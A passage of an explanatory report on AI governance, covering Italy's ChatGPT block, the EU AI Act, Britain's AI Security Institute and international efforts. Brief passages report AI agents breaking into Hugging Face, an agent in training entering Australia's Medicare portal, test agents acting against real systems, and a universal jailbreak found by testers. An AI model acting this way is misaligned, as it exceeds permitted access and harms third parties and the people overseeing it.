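Economists also used the block as a natural experiment. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how activity changed between the Monday to Thursday before the block and the Monday to Thursday after it, and compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries.

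Overall, the block had no significant effect on how much code Italians produced or how good it was. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The increase in accepted changes holds up well when the economists correct for having tested many outcomes, but the evidence for the increase in output is weaker. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Beginners may have done better because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's wrong answers, but the economists acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been distracting them.

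These results replace a much larger estimate. In April 2023, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days. That study covered about 8,000 users, and the fall was in how often programmers with a listed employer or other organisation published a finished version of their software. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. It is therefore uncertain whether the block lowered or raised productivity. AI models are far better at programming now, so a block today would probably harm programmers more.

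The evidence that people got around the block is more consistent. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on Google's relative scale than the estimated level without the block. They averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where users are, rose by about 9 percent. Use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed, which fits with people trying to avoid detection.

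Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid tools for bypassing such blocks, so the block may have been more effective at work than at home. It was an unreliable way to control what people used, and it mainly affected OpenAI, which wanted to do business in Italy legally.

### What the AI Act requires of model makers

The AI Act sets basic duties for nearly all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold.

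| Duty | Which models | Where it could change a model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents and inform companies that build on the model | General-purpose | Nothing directly |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | General-purpose | Training |
| Notify the Commission that the model is in development | Systemic risk | Nothing directly |
| Test the model, then assess and reduce its risks | Systemic risk | Testing and alteration, and release if the risk is too great |
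| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk | Nothing directly, though a report could lead to alteration |
| Protect the model from theft | Systemic risk | Release |

A lab must have a copyright policy to sell a model in the EU. Unlike Australia's proposed protection for artists, this duty applies wherever the lab trained the model. The policy only has to comply with EU law, which does not give every artist a veto over the use of their work.

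The act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the act. A company that refuses has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's AI company, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter is the most demanding for a frontier lab, so the company's main objection was probably not to testing and risk management.

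A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a lab with annual revenue of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, forty times the Italian fine. The Commission can also demand information, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such orders could directly affect a model's testing, alteration or release.

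### What has started and what is late

The EU has delayed only part of the AI Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties on model makers or the Commission's power to enforce those duties.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None |
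| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Labels and hidden marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Existing systems had until 2 December to add hidden marks |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| Rules for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

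Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates, and Yicai reports the same dates from the Commission. The postponement matters most to companies that use AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, while the new ban matters more to the labs, which may have to alter image generators that can produce such pictures. In January 2026 the Commission had already opened an investigation under a separate law on online platforms into X over sexual images made with Grok.

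The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* plays down the importance of August 2026. The Commission's AI Office had been receiving information from providers and discussing their risk management with them for a year. The AI Office prefers to start with these "technical compliance dialogues" and treats its legal powers as a backup. The talks may have changed how labs test their models, but outsiders can't tell because the talks are private.

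### The first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty companies received requests. If so, many were not frontier labs. The blog also reports that the copyright requests were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

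By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in was the first serious test of the act's duty to report incidents. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the act. Both reports could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post, or if Benifei had not heard about the notice.

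In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also mentioned the power to recall a model, which the Commission had never before publicly raised in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews reported on the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model maker or ordered a withdrawal so far.

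*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model in training, so its maker could argue that the act did not yet apply. But some duties begin earlier, since a company must notify the Commission while it is still developing one of the most advanced models. If the exemption does cover internal models like this one, the EU will have the same gap that Australia risks leaving in its own bill.

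Staffing is another limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The 72 people now working on compliance and safety can probably question a handful of frontier labs closely, but could hardly do so with thirty companies at once.

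American opposition may be a bigger obstacle. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile partly because of this kind of opposition, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues. He also cites the act's repeated delays, but that argument is less convincing because the rules for AI models took effect on time. The Google fine suggests the Commission will sometimes act despite such threats, but recalling an American lab's main product would be a much larger step.

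### Whether European rules spread worldwide

If labs follow the act only in Europe, it will do little for people elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues attribute the case against a Brussels effect for AI, in which companies would follow EU rules worldwide, to a 2026 work by Christoph. On this argument, the GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that collected and stored personal data, and once they had paid for this, they had no reason to keep a second, weaker system for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is training the model, and only the paperwork has to differ between markets.

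Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code of Practice would have a Brussels effect because it regulates the model and not the individual products built on it. A signatory that wanted weaker safety outside the EU would have to maintain a second model, so the code would become the worldwide minimum for every company that signed.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may mean changing the model itself, provided that the EU sets its requirements early enough to affect development. For frontier labs, the disagreement therefore depends on whether the code makes them change their models in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

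Iradukunda's argument also works better for some measures than for others. A lab tests a model once and the result is valid in every country, so the lab saves nothing by ignoring a fault it has found. Filters are easier to vary by country, since a lab could in principle run one like Anthropic's June 2026 classifier only for European users.

Companies' actions so far partly support each side. OpenAI's response to Italy supports Christoph's conclusion but weakens his contrast with the GDPR, because OpenAI split even its GDPR compliance by region. It gave only Europeans the form for keeping chats out of training. Meta's and X's concessions also covered only Europeans' posts, but a model trained without those posts is the same in Texas as in Europe. A regional rule about data can therefore change a worldwide product, though probably only slightly.

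Hidden marks in AI-made content also seem to be a worldwide change. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling such content, according to Yicai. They include OpenAI, which now marks its audio output. But the change isn't due to Europe alone, since the White House obtained a promise about marking in 2023 and China made labels compulsory in 2025.

Published safety frameworks have the same problem, since a lab that publishes one in 2026 may be following the EU code, California law or its own earlier policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, including the EU code's safety chapter and several American state bills. All nine call for labs to publish a safety framework, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. The state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored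 what the industry already did.

A better test would use something that only the EU requires. CSIS finds that the European rules cover risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American bills leave out. Iradukunda would be right about at least one important measure if the code's signatories began assessing every new model for large-scale manipulation only after they signed, and used the results to change the version they sell worldwide. Christoph would be right if they wrote the assessment for the AI Office and left the model unchanged. Researchers could check by comparing the labs' published model reports from before and after the code, but no such comparison seems to exist yet.

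Both arguments assume that a lab will sell its best model in Europe. The lab could instead release that model only in other places, either to avoid the rules or until it is sure of complying. European users would then have a weaker model or have to wait for the best one, and everyone else would have a model that the EU had not changed.

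## Britain's AI Security Institute and the rules of twenty middle powers

Britain is outside the European Union and has no equivalent of the AI Act, but American labs have let its officials examine unreleased models since early 2024. Few other middle powers have such access. A 2026 study of twenty middle powers, including Britain, found very little binding law on the companies that build the models.

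### Access by agreement

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early access to their models for safety research. The government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. By February 2024 the institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 new researchers in about four months, and begun testing models before their release. Its budget was about £66 million a year by 2025, which is less than Anthropic spent on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

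The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But labs have reasons to cooperate, because they get free testing from specialists who work with Britain's cyber security agency, and they can tell customers and legislators that a government has examined their products. Microsoft, which also agreed to testing by the American and British bodies, said that good tests help it find out whether its systems work as intended, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The AI Security Institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

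### How a test runs

A test starts when a company submits a model, ideally some weeks before release. Schwab and colleagues, whose study of middle powers also covers the institute, list red-teaming and three other kinds of test:

- Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network.
- Uplift tests compare what people can do with the model's help and without it.
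- Safeguard tests check how easily someone can get around the protections against misuse.

The AI Security Institute's tests cover subjects including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence over people, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Many of the tests run on Inspect, software that the institute wrote and gives away. Several other countries' institutes now use it too.

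These tests can do harm. In July 2026 the institute gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test, because a real attacker would have it, and some agents acted against real people and systems. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events in ten runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most testing around the end of September with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

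The institute gives its detailed findings to the developer and mostly publishes combined results, such as the December 2025 report on more than 30 models described in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). This probably helps to keep the labs willing to cooperate, and it avoids giving attackers instructions, but outsiders usually can't see which companies fixed a fault.

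### Faults found and fixed

The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and the companies have described a few of the repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological misuse safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI addressed some with engineering fixes and others by further training the classifiers that flag dangerous requests. The same month Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that government testers had found. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response, because blocking that one technique would have left similar ones open.

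These changes came at two of the five points, testing and alteration, and they pass the counterfactual test reasonably well. The companies' own testers had missed the faults, and the companies fixed them after the reports. The labs might have found the same weaknesses later, perhaps after an attacker had. But both companies wanted their safeguards to work, so the institute was helping them do what they already intended. No lab is known to have delayed or cancelled a release because the institute objected, and the institute could not have forced one to.

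### Bypassed in September 2026

The institute helped test Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. By 9 September, Anthropic had released a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute's riskiest cyber tests were on hold at the time, so it might not have been able to examine the model fully anyway.

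On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior US official said, "they're American companies," and added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

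The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Though short, it showed how weak the British arrangement is, because the companies complied with their home government's request even though it had no more legal force than Britain's.

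If the AI Security Institute loses early access, it can still test models after their public release, and it can download open-weight models without anyone's permission. The institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. But attackers may already be using any fault the institute finds after release. Even early access may not leave much time. Schwab and colleagues cite research in which outside evaluators of frontier models reported that access was inconsistent and that they had days rather than weeks for their work.

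### The missing British bill

A law could make access less dependent on goodwill. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still has no such law.

In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks to address. On 12 October the government announced a set of security measures. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) lists tweaks to legislation and new incident response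 among them. A month later Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as relying on the labs' goodwill.

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. A legal duty to submit models for testing would stop labs from skipping tests, but it might lead companies to share only what the law required. It would not have settled the September dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British duty to hand over their models and an American request not to. They could have avoided the conflict by delaying the models' release in Britain.

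Britain has one advantage over other middle powers, which is that Google DeepMind is based in London. But DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company, and Schwab and colleagues still count Britain as having no frontier developer of its own. Parliament could in principle regulate what DeepMind's staff do in London, including how they train and test models, but Google could move the work abroad. American officials also have power over the London office, because an export order like the one in June, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees, could bar DeepMind's British researchers from using their own company's models.

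### Twenty jurisdictions, 382 provisions

To find out what middle powers had required on AI, Schwab and colleagues studied 19 countries, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, plus the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched for every law, guideline, strategy or bill that dealt with general-purpose AI, and found 101 documents. They extracted each provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, or reporting serious incidents. The researchers used an AI model to propose many of the classifications and checked each one against the original text.

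They recorded 382 provisions, noting for each who had to act, at what stage, and whether the document was binding. They also recorded 205 absences, where a full search of a country's documents found nothing on a subject.

Of the provisions, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of these, and half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

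| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Whom they mainly reach |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Companies that build or supply AI, including model developers |
| Brazil | 18 | Courts, election campaigns and people who break criminal law |
| Britain | 12 | Online services and people who break criminal law |
| South Korea | 8 | AI businesses, including model developers |
| Japan | 0 | Nobody, though its guidance is influential |

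Britain has 16 documents with 44 provisions, but these counts are misleading. The 12 binding provisions are all in two laws, on online safety and on crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The one working provision on incidents calls for companies to have reporting procedures but does not call for them to report anything.

Evaluation is the subject most relevant to frontier labs. The researchers found 136 provisions on it. Six are binding, and only four of those require anyone to carry out an evaluation. Ninety of the 136 allow or require the organisation to assess itself. Most provisions that call for safety testing don't specify what counts as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

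According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a developer to have its model evaluated, but the detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a second example. That article is much weaker than the European duty because it only directs companies to try to get certain high-impact AI systems checked before supplying them. Even under the European duty, developers can do the testing themselves.

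The study covered only documents, so it does not show whether anyone obeyed them. The researchers left out defence and national security, where governments may have secret arrangements with the labs. They based their four subjects partly on the EU's own act, which helps the EU's rules look complete. Their search ended before Australia announced in November that it planned to create a regulator.

### South Korea's law and Japan's guidance

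South Korea is the only country in the study that has written its own binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details. Companies that develop or supply the most advanced models must assess and manage the risks of those models.

South Korea's duties for advanced models apply only to a model that meets three conditions. Its training must have taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it must be among the most advanced of its time, and its possible effects must be serious enough. The EU presumes that its strictest duties apply above a threshold ten times lower, though a company can challenge this. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties by default, but none of the Korean ones.

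The Korean law does not name catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Financial companies have such a channel, but only under voluntary guidelines. A draft rule on the most powerful models, published for consultation in the summer, may close part of the gap. Fines are at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which is tiny for a frontier lab, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. There appears to be no published evidence that a lab has changed a model because of the act.

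Japan has no binding provisions, yet its guidance may affect companies more than Korea's law does. A government guideline from June 2026 requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. A lab that wants these contracts has a commercial reason to supply test results, whatever the guideline's legal status. A Japanese expert also told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study's 22 percent may therefore understate the pressure on companies in some countries.

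### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, believes that middle powers should largely give up trying to influence how frontier models are built. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which he published in January 2026, mainly addresses AI safety campaigners. Many of them reason that the worst risks arise when labs develop models, which happens in the United States and China, so work in other countries should aim to influence those two.

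Leicht thinks this fails for political reasons. A middle power's strongest tool is access to its market, and labs will accept conditions that are easy to meet. If a condition becomes a burden, they can ask the American government for help and use their own economic weight. Laws that set such conditions worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with Europe's data protection rules, because officials could build up compliance quietly before opposition formed. AI now gets far too much attention for that. He expects treaties to do no better, because he sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

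He also thinks the attempt does damage. In the United States, it lets opponents dismiss safety rules as a European import. At home, it means asking a government to use its limited influence over Washington to benefit the whole world, which makes safety experts less welcome when that government plans its own AI policy.

He wants those experts to work on how AI spreads through their own economies. Middle powers are attractive targets for criminals and often badly prepared, so they need better defences against misuse. They are also exposed economically. If American AI replaces workers in a country without a frontier lab, the income moves abroad, and the government can't tax the lab to support the people who lost their jobs. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue more optimistically in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and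 economies.

The September episode supports Leicht's view of American power, but his claim that outside influence doesn't work is too sweeping. British testers got safeguards changed, and Italy got OpenAI to change how it handled data. The labs gave up little by making these changes, as Leicht would expect, but a small fix to a safeguard can still prevent a serious attack.

Rules on deployment also can't prevent an accident during a lab's internal training, like the Medicare breach. Leicht could answer that a better-defended portal might have kept OpenAI's agent out, and that Australia can secure its own websites without asking anyone.

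He allows that middle powers might again influence AI development from a position of strength. According to Reed, he now thinks a group of allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years. If they succeeded, they would become host states, and his argument about middle powers would no longer apply to them.

### The mapping authors' reply

Schwab and colleagues accept much of this, including that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind the frontier labs. They add that these governments have mostly made the change Leicht recommends, since the great majority of the provisions concern how public bodies, platforms, banks and other organisations use AI. They consider this deliberate, not a failed attempt to regulate model developers.

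They disagree with him about how much remains possible. Many governments have built institutes that can test models, but these lack the legal authority to act on the results. A parliament can grant that authority without waiting for an international agreement. Countries can also pool their influence. If several large economies required the same evidence from anyone selling AI to their governments, labs in any country would have a reason to produce it. A country without powers of its own could pass its records of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which could use its powers against the developer.

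The study is weakest on legal authority, because it shows that the power is missing but not that a middle power could use it. A British institute with the right to block a release would still need a model to test, and in September the US government controlled access. Joint purchasing looks more promising. The buyers would ask the labs for evidence in return for revenue, and American officials would find it harder to object to a customer's terms than to a foreign regulator's order. Japan already buys AI this way, but the study describes no group of countries that has agreed on common terms.

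## Summits, the G7 code and the United Nations

Middle powers that want to pool their influence over the frontier labs already have many forums. Since 2019 governments have agreed on shared principles, held four global AI summits, written a G7 code for developers, negotiated a treaty and created two United Nations bodies. In 2026 the United States and China also held talks on AI. Only the treaty creates legal duties, and those duties bind states rather than labs.

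| Effort | Who is supposed to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Governments, and organisations that build or use AI | Nothing enforceable |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Governments | Nothing enforceable |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and follow it, with no penalty for failing |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers of advanced AI | Eleven voluntary actions, with optional reporting |
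| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Scientists and governments | Publish reports and meet |
| US–China talks, 2026 | The two governments | Hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents |

### The OECD principles and the Council of Europe treaty

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted five AI principles in May 2019. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, and be robust and safe, and the people who build or run it should be accountable for how it works. A month later, the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The United States and China, as G20 members, have therefore both accepted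 these principles without having to change their laws.

The OECD has probably had more effect through its definition of an AI system, which it revised in 2023. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty use very similar wording. A shared definition helps a company work out which of its products a foreign law covers, though the definition itself doesn't require any change to them.

The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it must ensure that public bodies respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The state must also address risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's rules to them or by taking other measures. The convention mostly excludes national security and research on unreleased systems, and it provides for no fines. The United States signed under Biden, but a country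 isn't bound until it ratifies. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention might require a European ministry to change how it uses a model, but it would probably have no noticeable effect on the lab that trained the model.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several governments and labs also agreed to cooperate on testing models before release. The summit deserves only part of the credit for that testing, because Rishi Sunak had announced five months earlier that three labs had offered access to their models. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

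In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, and companies made their own promises. Political interest in safety then faded. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, describes a Paris summit in February 2025 that focused more on AI's benefits than its risks, which disappointed some civil society groups. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

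At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading AI companies promised to share findings from anonymised data on how people use AI, and to test models better in more languages. The second promise could change how labs test models, but it is voluntary, like the rest.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, in which it would identify the severe risks its models could pose, set the level of risk that would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below that level.

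Suppose a lab decides that it must never release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Its framework should then describe the test that would detect this ability, the safeguards the lab would add, and what it would do if they proved too weak. In that case, the lab has promised not to develop or deploy the model. This promise is much stronger than any the White House obtained in 2023. But the companies set their own limits, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. Wilhelm notes that they agreed to tell trusted bodies, such as their home governments, more than they tell the public.

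By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the American evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with a published framework, all of them among the 20 signatories. The other eight signatories included the French lab Mistral and all three Chinese companies. The framework from Elon Musk's xAI was only a draft.

The dates are good evidence that the deadline mattered. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't explain those three. But Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. It is hard to think of another reason for six companies to publish such similar documents at once.

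Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other 11 would have scored only 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would accept, to specify which AI abilities would make them pause development, or to search systematically for risks nobody had thought of.

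These criteria went beyond what the companies had promised, so a low score does not by itself mean that a company broke its promise. The missing thresholds for pausing are more serious, because a company that has not decided when to stop can hardly keep a promise to stop, and outsiders would have trouble showing that it had broken that promise.

### Who reports under the G7 code

The G7 began its work on advanced AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023 and produced a code of conduct that autumn. In it, the G7 asks developers to take 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their models and marking AI-made content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a scheme through which companies can report how they follow the code by answering 39 open questions in seven sections.

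*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 organisations had filed by late November 2025. Japan had the most filers, with nine, and the United States had seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and the remaining four were single filers in South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. None were from Britain, France or Italy, the other three G7 members. The filers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and telecommunications companies, and three filers had fewer than ten employees. Chinese labs are not eligible, because a filer must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or a partner body, or that has adopted the OECD's principles.

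The reports are hard to compare. They run from 9 to 60 pages, and each organisation chose whether to describe one model, the whole company or both. Thirteen reports described company-wide practice, ten combined that with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models. Several organisations answered "not applicable" to a number of questions. This makes it hard to tell whether one lab tests for biological risks more thoroughly than another. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, companies they interviewed objected.

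Bogen and colleagues also found benefits inside the companies. Answering the questions can make departments of a large company coordinate, and it may push a less experienced company to improve its procedures. This is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part, and nobody verifies the reports. The questions cover an organisation's general practices, so even an honest report may not show whether the code changed any particular model.

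### From a national text to an international one

Much of the G7 code's content comes from a national measure, the eight promises that the White House obtained in July 2023. Each promise has a counterpart among the code's 11 actions, including the unusual one to apply AI to the world's greatest challenges. The other three actions concern internal governance, technical standards, and safeguards for data and copyright. The Biden administration had said that it wanted the promises to support Japan's work in the G7.

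The OECD later turned the code into its 39 questions. As a result, Japanese companies that had made no promises to the White House explained in 2025 how they handled red-teaming and watermarks. An American government text had reached them in about two years, without a treaty or a law.

Japan, a middle power, has tried the same thing. It raised AI principles at a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016, and a year later published draft guidelines for developers, labelled "for International Discussions". It supported an OECD conference on AI that autumn, and held the G20 presidency when the group endorsed its AI principles in 2019. Japan's influence is easier to see in the timing of these events than in the wording of the OECD's principles. Transparency, safety, privacy and accountability appear in both the Japanese draft and the OECD's list, but they also appear in dozens of other documents from those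 years, so the OECD might well have chosen them without Japan.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel may assess evidence but cannot set rules, and the dialogue is a meeting, so neither can require AI labs to do anything.

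The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners then met in Geneva for two days, according to allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (2026).

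A shared assessment is most useful to governments without their own experts, which include most UN members. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both scientific independence and political support, and that bodies lose their authority when they lose this balance. The American objections put political support in doubt from the start. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the organisers of the next dialogue to build it around the panel's findings, which suggests that the link between the panel and the dialogue is still loose.

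### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written by specialists after the May visit, describes the new channels for dialogue as promising but uncertain. In September, the two governments' regular trade talks included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

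The written agreements date from the Washington visit of 23–25 September. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), commits the two countries to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes both commitments and adds that the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term missing from the Chinese list. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give.

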